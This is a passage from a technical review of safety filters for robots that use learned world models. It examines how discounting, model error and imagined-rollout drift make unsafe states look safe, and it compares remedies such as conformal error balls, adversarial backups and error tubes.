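| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Judged safe beyond (true brakes, 5 m/s²) | Judged safe beyond (model's brakes, 5.25 m/s²) |
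|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 10.00 m | 9.52 m |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 9.99 m | 9.51 m |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 9.86 m | 9.40 m |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 8.74 m | 8.37 m |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 5.46 m | 5.33 m |

The column for the true brakes contains no model error, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ a cart 8.75 m from the wall still counts as safe and hits it at 3.5 m/s. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a cart 5.5 m away counts as safe and hits the wall at 6.7 m/s. An effective horizon longer than the manoeuvre does not prevent this misclassification, since the horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100 steps and the cart needs only 40 to stop.

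As its supporters say, discounting reduces the model's contribution to the error, which is the gap between the last two columns. The gap shrinks from 48 cm without a discount to 37 cm at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 14 cm at 0.95. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount removes 11 cm of model error and adds 126 cm of its own. Both errors make the cart look safer than it is, so they add up and widen the band of states wrongly judged safe from 48 cm to 163 cm.

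The discount removes so little because it reduces weight over time, and time is only a rough guide to where the model goes wrong. Of the 48 cm, 37 cm arises in the first 20 steps, where the weights are still high. An error caused by missing data can occur at the first imagined step, where a discount offers almost no protection, as with the "teleporting" car.

Discounting could help with a model that errs in the other direction. If the model predicted 4.75 m/s² of braking, its undiscounted value would require 10.53 m, and a discount factor of about 0.9964 would bring that back to 10 m. But an engineer would have to know the model's bias to choose that discount factor, and could then correct the model instead.

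The effect of discounting also depends on the shape of the margin. When the margin is the distance to the wall, it is large and positive in the early steps, which raises the average. A classifier's margin levels off. Suppose it were +1 before the wall and −1 beyond it. A cart moving at 10 m/s that cannot avoid the wall hits it within 40 steps, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ every such state would correctly get a negative value. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the boundary would fall to about 5.4 m, much as it does with distance. Latent safety filters use learned classifiers, so a moderate discount should affect them less than the table suggests, if their scores do level off.

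### Raising the discount factor during training

Learning is faster with a low $\gamma$ but more accurate with a high one, so many programs *anneal* $\gamma$, raising it from low to high during training. Seo and colleagues raise it from 0.85 to 0.9999 when training their filter for manipulation tasks, which lengthens the effective horizon from about 7 steps to 10,000. For their simulated car, they keep $\gamma$ at 0.9999 throughout.

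Hsu and colleagues use a steeper schedule for some of their tasks. It starts $\gamma$ at 0.8, halves $1-\gamma$ after every 5% of the training run, and stops at $\gamma = 0.999999$. They report that starting as high as 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and kept the network from learning the value well.

This order has a further advantage for an avoid value. At $\gamma = 0.85$, the critic would classify the cart as safe from only 2.4 m away, a large error towards safety. Once $\gamma$ is high, backups can correct such an error quickly, because a failure $N$ steps ahead needs only about $N$ rounds of backups to affect the current state's value. Correcting an error towards danger could take tens of thousands of rounds.

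Annealing $\gamma$ preserves the convergence argument for discounting, because the backup is a contraction at every stage, but it gives no lasting protection against model error. The final value depends on the final $\gamma$, and at 0.9999 a state 25 steps ahead has almost full weight. The cart's false safes then span 49 cm, of which 48 cm arises because the model overestimates the brakes. The early stages, with lower $\gamma$, only help the critic reach this final value. Stopping at 0.99 would keep a little protection against model error, but it would also produce the false safes in the table.

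The published filters in effect favour accuracy in this trade-off. They use the discount to make learning converge and rely on rollout caps to limit drift.

### Removing the distortion

If the discount makes doomed states look safe, an engineer can demand more than a positive value. Akametalu and colleagues derive how much more. Let $M$ be the largest possible margin, and suppose that every unavoidable failure happens within $N$ steps. A doomed state then has a discounted value of at most

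$$M\,(1-\gamma^N),$$

so a filter that requires a higher value than this rejects every doomed state. Their proof concerns their own discounted value, but the limit also holds for the backup of Fisac and colleagues. A failure state has a value of at most zero, and each backup towards the present mixes in at most $(1-\gamma)M$.

Akametalu and colleagues tested the idea on a system much like the cart, with a position, a speed and a limited acceleration. The original threshold gave a set that contained the exact safe set, and the raised threshold gave a set inside it. A weaker discount narrowed the gap between the two.

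For failures up to 14 steps away and margins of at most 1, the raised threshold is 0.51 at $\gamma = 0.95$, which would also block many states that are safe by a modest margin. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ it is only 0.0014. Nakamura and colleagues already use a threshold of at least 0.3 on their manipulation tasks, which at $\gamma = 0.9999$ would offset the discount's distortion for failures up to about 3,500 steps away. At such settings, the discount is a negligible source of false safes, and nearly all of the threshold is available to offset other errors.

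Another remedy is to choose a value whose sign does not depend on the discount. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that equals $\beta^k$ if a policy reaches a chosen base set after $k$ steps without breaking a constraint, and 0 otherwise. For the cart, the base set could be standing still in front of the wall. The backup for the best achievable value is a contraction with factor $\beta$. For a fixed policy, the discounted value is positive in the same states as the undiscounted one, because taking longer to reach the base set reduces the value but never makes it zero.

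A neural network has to learn this value, and it may not reliably distinguish small values from zero. At $\beta = 0.99$, a safe arrival after 500 steps is worth only 0.0066. If the dynamics are random, a positive value shows only that the policy has some chance of arriving safely.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, address the conflict between stability and accuracy at its source. In Fisac and colleagues' backup, both depend on $\gamma$: stable learning needs it below 1, and an accurate value needs it close to 1. Chen and colleagues leave the margins undiscounted and look ahead a random number of steps $n$. They count violations as positive. With the signs reversed, their target is

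$$\min\big\{\ell_t,\ \ell_{t+1},\ \dots,\ \ell_{t+n-1},\ b\big\}.$$

With probability $\delta^n$, $b$ is the critic's value for the state at step $n$. Otherwise it is a number so high that the minimum ignores it. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the average look-ahead, $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, while any $\delta$ below 1 makes the backup a contraction. Averaging $\delta^n$ over the random look-ahead gives a contraction factor of at most

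$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}.$$

With $\lambda$ and $\delta$ both at 0.99, this is about 0.5. Each backup therefore at least halves the largest error, compared with a 1% reduction for the ordinary backup at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The distortion disappears fully only as $\lambda$ approaches 1. For smaller $\lambda$, the target sometimes ignores everything after step $n$, which again biases it towards judging states safe. With margins of +1 and −1 and both parameters at 0.99, states up to 166 steps before a failure keep a negative value, compared with 68 steps for the ordinary backup at $\gamma = 0.99$.

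In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues found that their method located the boundary of the safe set and estimated margins better than one-step learning did. They gradually raised the one-step baseline's discount factor from 0.9 to only 0.99, so part of its disadvantage may come from distortion due to discounting, which a factor of 0.9999 would nearly remove. They also evaluated a given policy, but a safety filter needs the value of the safest policy.

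Their targets come from rollouts of the robot and its simulator. In a latent safety filter, the margins would have to come from the world model. Current filters cap their rollouts at 20 to 30 steps, and an average look-ahead of 100 steps is several times that. Replacing the discount in this way would therefore make the critic depend more on long imagined rollouts, whose margins have drifted.

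## The case for lowering the safety value to cover model error

Short rollouts, multi-step training and discounting all leave some model error in the safety value. Engineers can measure this error and lower the value to compensate. The program finds the states consistent with an error of the measured size and uses the lowest safety value among them. The error is easy to measure at runtime, because each new observation can be compared with the last prediction. A robot that stops too early loses time, which is less serious than spilling the sweets by stopping too late.

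Latent safety filters already make a crude allowance for model error when they require a safety value of 0.3 instead of 0. But this threshold stays the same whether the model is predicting well or badly.

### A ball around each prediction

Cao and Bansal's filter recalculates the allowance for model error at every step. It uses the ordinary world model and safety value and changes only the runtime check.

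1. **Measure the error.** When an observation arrives, the program encodes it and computes the distance between the encoded latent and the predicted one, $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$.
2. **Set a radius.** The radius $q_{t+1}$ is a quantile of the errors so far. At a level of $\alpha_t = 0.2$, for example, about 80% of past errors lie below it.
3. **Find the worst nearby state.** The model predicts the next latent under the task policy's action. The program then searches a ball around that prediction for the latent with the lowest safety value:

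$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})} V(z).$$

4. **Decide.** The filter compares $\bar V$, in place of $V$, with its usual threshold.

The level $\alpha_t$ changes with experience, by a rule called *adaptive conformal inference*:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. In the robot-arm experiments, the target $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, which balances out when one error in five exceeds the radius. Five misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to 0. The quantile is then infinite, and only the cap $q_{\max}$ limits the ball.

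The radius is capped because a large ball contains vectors that match no real situation, and the critic's score for such a vector means little. To choose the cap for a simulated arm, Cao and Bansal took 100 recorded trajectories and found the error that 90% of the steps in each trajectory stayed below. They set the cap at 2.0, the level that 95% of these errors stayed below. A new deployment starts with the radius at the cap, so the filter is most cautious before it has any error measurements.

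### What the coverage theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the new trajectory is *exchangeable* with the calibration trajectories, meaning that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius is then at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

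where $T$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the shares left out in the two stages of choosing the cap (10% and 5% for the simulated arm).

For a 100-step run of the simulated arm, this limit comes to 47%. For a ten-second run of the real arm, where both shares were 25%, it comes to 56% and holds with a probability of only 75%. The actual rate of misses is probably much closer to the target of 20%. Still, the theorem limits only the average over time, so the misses could all occur in the second when the robot is about to fail.

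The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the safety value is correct. Even if the ball contains the true next latent, the value may be too high throughout the ball, as it is for the braking cart. The cart's predicted speed is off by 0.0125 m/s after one step. At 10 m/s, a ball of that radius lowers the value by less than 3 cm, but the value is 48 cm too high because the same error entered it at every step of braking. The radius would have to be about 18 times the one-step error to offset this. A ball applied at runtime only covers error in the prediction that the filter is about to evaluate, not the errors that training has already built into the value.

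A learned value may be steep enough that a modest ball lowers it a lot, so the shortfall could be smaller in practice. Only experiments can settle this.

### Why two other warning signals stayed quiet

When the simulated car entered the slippery zone described earlier, the latent error rose sharply. The ball grew, the pessimistic value fell, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car clear of the obstacle. The car crashed when it used the filters they compared theirs with.

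One of these was ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026). It applies the same adaptive rule to a different signal, the amount by which the critic's earlier score exceeds its bootstrapped target. ACoFi computes that target with the latent encoded from the real next observation, and adds a quantile of these signals to the threshold that the task policy's next action must pass.

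Real observations therefore affect the signal only through the values the critic assigns them. In the slippery zone, the critic had learned from a slower car, so the signal stayed at zero. For the braking cart, the signal would be only about 2.4 cm per step, again a small part of the 48 cm.

Huriot and colleagues guarantee that, in the long run, the task policy takes the *learned* value below the chosen threshold on at most a share $\alpha$ of steps. They say that this does not certify the safety policy. In their simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the number of unsafe steps fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to 20 with ACoFi at its most cautious setting, and the car reached 0.8 goals per run instead of 1.2. But the experiments also relied on the learned value, counting a step as unsafe when that value was too low, so an error in the value would not show up in these figures.

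Ensemble disagreement, which Seo and colleagues use in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* to mark unfamiliar latent states as failures, also gave no warning. When Cao and Bansal mapped it over positions and headings, it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside. The ensemble's training data probably included many cars in those positions, all moving at the normal speed. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, disagreement did no better than chance at flagging obstacles that had disappeared from a driving model's imagined rollouts.

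### Results on a simulated and a real arm

The slippery car is a single constructed example of how the signals differ. In Cao and Bansal's larger simulation, a robot arm must pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. With no added disturbance, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. The ordinary latent filter tended to intervene only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

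Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the time each prediction covers from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, and by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Their filter still had the highest success rate, and it had far fewer failures than the ordinary filter or ACoFi. The ensemble filter had even fewer failures, but largely because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before. After an intervention, the task policy has to resume from a position it was never trained on.

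The task on a real robot arm was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- **Ordinary conditions.** All four filters rescued many of the failures.
- **A sudden jerk of the dustpan.** The ordinary filter and ACoFi rescued almost none. Cao and Bansal's filter and the ensemble filter both did well.
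- **Camera images delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second.** Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued a significant number, and the best of the others rescued half as many.

The search over the ball increased the computing time from 18 milliseconds per step with the ordinary filter to about 40, which is within the arm's limit of 67.

These results are encouraging and include tests on real hardware, but the tests suit the method. Delayed images and a changed time step both make observations differ from predictions, and the filter measures that difference. A model error that stays small at each step but builds up over many, like the cart's, would be a harder test. The filter is also reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. It becomes more cautious only after the model has been visibly wrong, which is too late if the accident happens at the first large error.

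### Pessimism inside the backup

Seo and Bajcsy apply the worst case during training. In their method, LUCID, an *adversary* may alter every imagined transition within a set $\mathcal{F}$ of plausible alternatives, and it always picks the one that is worst for the robot:

$$V_{\text{rob}}(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\, \min_{f^d \in \mathcal{F}}\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f^d}\big[V_{\text{rob}}(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

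Each backup passes its pessimism on to the one before, so the allowance grows with the number of steps to the failure.

In the cart example, suppose the adversary may change the predicted braking by up to 0.25 m/s², the size of the model's actual error. It will reduce the braking from 5.25 to 5 m/s² at every step, so the robust value is $D - v^2/10$, which is correct. Including the measured error in the backup therefore removes the entire 48 cm overestimate, while applying it at runtime removed less than 3 cm.

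Seo and Bajcsy prove more generally that if the true dynamics lie in the set, the robust value of a policy never exceeds its discounted value under the true dynamics. The argument resembles the one for discounting. A minimum over a set cannot be higher than the result for any one member, and further backups preserve the inequality. However, the discounted value under the true dynamics can itself be too optimistic.

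The result depends on the set of changes the adversary may make. If it may change the braking by 0.5 m/s², the cart's required distance becomes 10.53 m, which is 53 cm more than it needs. At 5.25 m/s², the adversary can cancel the brakes, and every moving cart is judged unable to avoid a crash. The shape of the set matters too. If the adversary could move the latent by 0.0125 in any direction, it could push a parked cart 1.25 cm towards the wall at every imagined step. Without a discount, no distance would then be safe for a cart that can only brake.

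LUCID limits the adversary in two ways. The altered distribution over next latents must stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's own prediction, so the adversary can move further where that prediction is more uncertain. The resulting latents must also lie where a separate network estimates that the training data are dense enough. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits using the largest score from each held-out trajectory. For their simulated car, each limit holds at every step of a new trajectory with 99% probability, again assuming exchangeability.

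The adversary is a neural network that shifts the mean and spread of the predicted distribution. It trains alongside the critic and the safety policy on imagined rollouts of up to 50 steps. Penalties discourage it from leaving the set but don't strictly prevent it.

The car is simple enough that the true worst-case answer can be computed on a grid. A hidden disturbance randomly reverses the steering in one version, and pushes the car sideways or along its path at up to 0.3 m/s in the other. A false alarm is a safe state that the filter classifies as unsafe.

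| Filter | Reversed steering: false safes | False alarms | Failures | Pushes: false safes | False alarms | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of 10 samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The ordinary filter averages over the model's predictions, so a rare bad outcome barely lowers the safety value. Taking the worst of ten random samples mostly fixes this and marks fewer unsafe cases as safe than LUCID does, but it raises many more false alarms under the pushes. LUCID has the fewest failures in both versions.

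Seo and Bajcsy then changed the set and retrained the filter.

| Set available to the adversary | Reversed steering: false safes | False alarms | Pushes: false safes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Half the divergence limit | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Twice the divergence limit | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| No familiarity limit | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |
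| Plain distance in place of divergence | 0.0% | 79.0% | 25.0% | 0.1% |

The best evidence on how worst cases compound comes from changing one limit on the adversary's pushes. Doubling it makes a good filter reject nearly three-quarters of all safe states, and halving it brings back most of the cases where the ordinary filter labels an unsafe state safe. The limit is hard to set partly because the adversary may use the largest plausible error at every step. Real errors that vary at random partly cancel, so a value that assumes the worst at every step overstates the danger by more the further away the failure is.

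The last row is also relevant to Cao and Bansal's filter, which uses plain distance. An implausible latent does less harm in that filter because it affects only one decision and never enters a backup.

### Hidden physics and model error

The car tests concern hidden disturbances, which even a perfect model would have to treat as uncertain. Another of Seo and Bajcsy's experiments comes closer to testing model error. A simulated arm tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The physics is fixed, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited camera view and the model's approximations. One task policy failed in 56% of runs without a filter, 39% with the ordinary filter and 18% with LUCID. For another policy, the figures were 51%, 35% and 25%. Success rates also rose, so LUCID did not reduce failures by stopping the arm. Without the familiarity limit, the arm never failed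 but also never completed the task.

Some of this gain may arise because LUCID's pessimism offsets optimism from discounting as well as from the model. The safety filters for this task used a discount factor of 0.95, at which an ordinary value can miss unavoidable failures more than 13 steps away.

A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. The team varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. Seo and Bajcsy report that the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%, but they don't name the condition behind the 44% in that summary. In their direct comparisons, LUCID had fewer failures than the ordinary filter on each of the three surfaces.

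LUCID cannot protect against an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. The familiarity limit may make this worse. For example, no recording showed the "teleporting" car inside the forbidden region, so a latent that places it there would look unfamiliar and the adversary could not choose it. Seo and Bajcsy reduce this risk by also building ensemble uncertainty into the margin, which makes the method depend on ensemble disagreement again.

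The two methods have complementary weaknesses. LUCID's set is fixed after calibration, so a new slippery patch would not widen it. Cao and Bansal's ball adapts but does not change the learned value. An engineer could combine them by searching a ball for the lowest robust value, though this would count some of the same error twice.

### Error tubes around a plan

A robot can also carry the error bounds through an explicit plan instead of using a learned safety value. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, called SLS². At each step, SLS² plans a few actions ahead in latent space and surrounds the planned path with a *tube*, a region that should contain the real path.

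The tube starts from the one-step errors $\varepsilon$ on a calibration set. The program learns their typical shape as a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then finds a number $q$ such that

$$\varepsilon^\top \Sigma^{-1} \varepsilon \le q$$

holds for a share $1 - \delta/T$ of them, where $T$ is the length of the plan. Splitting the allowed failure probability $\delta$ over the steps makes the bound hold for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The resulting ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the model predicts well, so it avoids some of the waste in a round ball.

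The program then propagates every possible error through a linear approximation of the dynamics. It also plans how the controller will react to each error, which slows the tube's growth. With a one-step error of 0.01 and differences that grow by 10% per step, the drift could reach 0.16 after ten steps. If the controller's corrections make differences shrink by 10% per step instead, the drift stays below 0.07. The plan is acceptable only if the failure classifier's score remains high enough across the whole tube and the tube stays in a region that the calibration data cover.

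In a simulated task that required a gripper to stay below 9 cm, SLS² kept to the limit in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for a similar planner without tubes. For two arms moving a rope over an obstacle, the figures were 100% and 69%. A latent safety filter scored 0% on the gripper task and 37% on the rope task, but the comparison with the planner without tubes better isolates the benefit of accounting for error. The filter was probably a poor example of its kind, because it did worse on the rope task than having no safety measure (54%).

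The guarantee covers less than the title suggests. It applies only to plans of 5 to 10 steps, and no safety value covers what happens after the plan ends. A plan could end with the cart still short of the wall but moving too fast to stop. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the allowed miscoverage at 0.4, so the calibration aims at only 60% coverage. Planning takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, even though the latent states on the constrained tasks have only 10 or 24 dimensions, compared with 544 for the simple driving filter.

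### Calibration data without recoveries

All of these bounds assume that the recorded errors resemble the ones the robot will meet, and a safety filter makes that less likely. When the filter intervenes, the robot brakes hard or pulls its arm back from a tilting vase. Recordings of ordinary work may contain few such movements, and the model may predict them worse. Cao and Bansal note that the exchangeability assumption can fail in this way. Seo and Bajcsy note that coverage may weaken as the adversary steers the imagined states away from the calibration data.

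Nath and colleagues describe the calibration set for SLS² as held out, but they report in their appendix that they built it from the same expert rollouts that trained the models. If the calibration and training sets share transitions, the measured errors will be smaller than the errors on new data, and the tubes will be too narrow.

Engineers could record new calibration trajectories with the filter switched on, so that the data include its interventions. But a new calibration changes when the filter intervenes, and therefore which states the robot visits. The engineers would have to repeat the process until the radius stopped changing, and each round would need some recordings of near-failures.

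## How far imagined rollouts drift in practice

How well the four remedies work depends on how fast drift grows, what shape it takes and whether any signal inside the model reveals it. Researchers have measured all three, but mostly in models that do not feed a safety filter.

### The system matters more than the model

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict the next physical state and then ran them forward on their own predictions. Their most controlled test used a three-variable linear system whose *eigenvalues* they could choose. Much like $L$ in the growth bound, the eigenvalues determine whether disturbances die out (all below 1 in size) or can grow without limit (at least one above 1). Prediction error rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too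 fast to plot. In stable systems, it soon levelled off.

Other factors mattered less. More noise raised the error but did not make it diverge faster. Going from 3 to 81 state variables hardly changed the error's growth with the strength of the dynamics held fixed. The ranking of model types changed from one simulated robot to the next.

In the linear test, however, Lambert and colleagues redrew the effect of the actions at random for every trajectory, so no model could have learned it. Setting that effect to zero cut the error about a hundredfold. Much of the error in the stable systems therefore came from movement that no model could have predicted, and always predicting zero worked about as well as the neural networks.

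A flat error curve can mean that the model's predictions have become unrelated to the real system. Suppose a state variable fluctuates around its average with variance $\sigma^2$. Two unrelated values of it have an average squared difference of $2\sigma^2$, so the average squared error stops growing at about that level. Always predicting the average would give an error of only $\sigma^2$. In most of the cases that Lambert and colleagues studied, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

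They also used recordings from two real robots, a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking quadruped. For the quadrotor, predictions over the same number of steps were clearly more accurate when the data came at a lower frequency, even though those steps covered more time. Accuracy seems to depend on how many times a model reuses its own output, as well as on how far ahead it predicts.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

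All of these models predicted physical states. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different pattern in the recurrent state-space model. They trained one version with continuous latents and one with categorical latents, using camera images from four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a "cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. They did five training runs per task.

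To measure drift in physical terms, they trained a decoder that estimates the robot's body positions from the latent. They ran the trained policy inside the model for 50 steps, replayed the same actions in the simulator, and measured the average distance between the imagined and real body positions. For comparison, they made one-step predictions from encoded latents, which real observations keep correcting. The decoder's mistakes affect both measurements, so the difference between them comes mainly from drift.

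The team also trained an ensemble of five one-step predictors, modelled partly on the ensemble in Seo and colleagues' safety filter. In each training run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten rollouts from each.

When the model received observations, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones as more images arrived. In pure imagination, drift grew from both kinds of start, but ensemble disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starts. It began high in rollouts from unfamiliar starts, then quickly fell to the same low level while the imagined body moved further from the real one.

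Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, and extreme readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The familiar starts are better evidence in this respect, because there the drift grew and the disagreement did not change with it. The paper plots its results as curves without tabulating the values, so it is hard to tell how large the drift was at a given step, such as step 25.

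Berger and colleagues propose an *attractor* as the explanation, a region towards which the model's dynamics pull imagined states. They projected the latents onto two dimensions and mapped the average direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts bent towards the paths that ordinary rollouts follow. On a similar task, a model of physical states behaved differently. Its predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement was high. This part of the work is qualitative because it relies on inspecting two-dimensional pictures from the best training run for each task, and they call the findings observations and not definitive.

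An attractor could hide drift. Suppose, for example, that the real robot stays at $x = 1$, but nearly all the training data lie near $x = 0$, and the model moves every state 10% closer to 0 at each step. The drift is 0.41 after 5 steps and 0.93 after 25. If disagreement is proportional to the distance from the data, it falls to 7% of its starting value by step 25. Disagreement only indicates how uncertain the next prediction is from the current imagined state, which by then is close to the training data.

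Adding up the disagreement over the whole rollout would fix this example if the disagreement matched the one-step error. It would not help where the networks share a bias, as they seem to have in the slippery-car test.

Over 5,000 rollouts in each setting, the model predicted rewards accurately when it had observations but systematically overestimated them when it did not. This is probably because a trained policy usually does well, so most of the states familiar to the model are rewarding ones. In a safety filter, the direction of such a bias would depend on what its recordings mostly contain.

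### The case that drift is predictable

Hansen and Wang (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of them. The model compresses each frame into a latent, and a transformer then generates the next latent by removing noise in a few steps.

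They use *hallucination* to mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they distinguish three kinds. In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder gets the scene wrong before any prediction starts. For example, it may give an unseen maze the walls of one from the training data. In *action-marginalised* hallucination, the predicted future barely depends on the action. In *scene-diverging* hallucination, something impossible happens during the rollout, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point, much like the car that "teleported" out of danger.

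They propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- how much a predicted latent changes when the program decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction is still changing in the later noise-removal steps
- how widely predictions spread when they start from different random noise.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of motion in the task. They tested the signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds. They scored each rollout by comparing its image error with the error from repeating the last real frame. Each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with this score, where 1 would be a perfect match.

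That is a strong correlation, but it pools sequences from 200 tasks. A signal could correlate this strongly just by differing between hard and easy tasks, even if it didn't show when a rollout goes wrong within a task, which is what a robot's safety filter has to detect.

Motion also complicates the result because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, which affects both the score and the signals after the division. Hansen and Wang also tested how well each signal identifies cases where the model did no better than repeating the frame. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. The three signals scored 0.919, 0.939 and 0.934, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.927. The signals had a larger advantage over motion in detecting ignored actions, scoring between 0.868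 and 0.887 compared with 0.803 for motion.

### How much better data help

Hansen and Wang attribute all three kinds of hallucination to gaps in the training data. In one test they continued training but sampled every task equally often, whereas the original training had favoured tasks with more frames. Rollout quality improved by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared image error. Part of that gain may come from the additional training. When only the image encoder's training used the new sampling, the gain was 0.42 decibels.

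The effect was much larger on the ten tasks absent from the model's training data, where its squared rollout error was roughly 18 times that of repeating the last frame. The team then collected 50 trajectories per task by steering towards situations where the first warning signal was high. After training on these, the model's error was about half that of repeating the last frame.

Little of this improvement came from reducing accumulated drift, because most of the error on new tasks was present before the first imagined step. When the team retrained only the dynamics, on trajectories with random actions, the error was still about 13 times that of repeating the frame. It fell below that baseline only when they also retrained the encoder.

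Better images did not always make the model more useful. Random-action data reduced the image error almost as much as targeted data did, but the score of a planner using the model fell from 0.276 to 0.228 after training on it, compared with 0.325 for targeted data and 0.362 for human play. With three episodes per task, the drop could be chance, but it suggests that image error is a poor measure of a model's usefulness for control.

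The training data's coverage also has to match the policy that drives the rollout. Over 20 trajectories on the one-legged Hopper, drift was much smaller when Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data.

### Errors that look like valid states

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) help explain why some errors can be detected from inside a model and others can't. They studied DINO-WM, the model behind the Skittles filter, on two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, without changing its weights. They trained a separate network on real transitions only. From the current latent and a predicted one, this network estimates how far and in which direction the prediction would have to move to become a plausible next state, and a long correction is a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

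The warning detected above-median prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze. Applying the correction at every step of a rollout on Wall reduced latent error by 8.2% at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth.

These gains are small because the method can detect only part of the error. It detects error that moves the latent to a state that couldn't follow the current one, such as a scene in which a wall has dissolved. The rest of the error moves the latent to a state that is possible but wrong. If the imagined agent has gone slightly too far down a corridor, for example, the scene is still valid, and only a real observation can reveal the mistake.

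Drift towards an attractor would mostly be of this undetectable kind. Every imagined state along the way resembles the training data, so the ensemble's members make similar predictions about it. Decoding the state and encoding it again should also return nearly the same latent, so the first of Hansen and Wang's signals would probably not detect the drift either. No published study seems to have tested this.

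The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hansen and Wang ask which of many short sequences the model will predict badly, while Berger and colleagues ask whether a signal keeps rising as a single rollout gets worse. An ensemble can identify the badly predicted sequences even if its signal doesn't keep rising within a rollout, and in the recurrent state-space model it did flag unfamiliar starts. A warning at the start of a rollout may therefore be informative even if the absence of one at step 40 is not.

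The remaining differences are harder to separate:

- **Horizon** probably explains little. The rollouts lasted 50 steps in one study and the sequences 24 frames in the other, but disagreement had already fallen early in the longer rollouts.
- **Signal** may explain more. Neither study tested the other's signals, and the spread among noise samples from one network is not the same as disagreement among five.
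- **Model type** could be decisive. Berger and colleagues suspect that the attractor comes from the way recurrent state-space models learn their latents. If so, a large transformer trained on 200 tasks might not have one.

The actions were also chosen differently. In *Biased Dreams*, the policy reacted to the imagined latents, which could steer a rollout back to familiar states. Latent safety filters train in the same way, and some use the same kind of model. For those filters, the pessimistic result is more relevant. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise treats accumulated rollout error and wrong uncertainty estimates as separate failures, so fixing one need not fix the other.

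### Error by horizon

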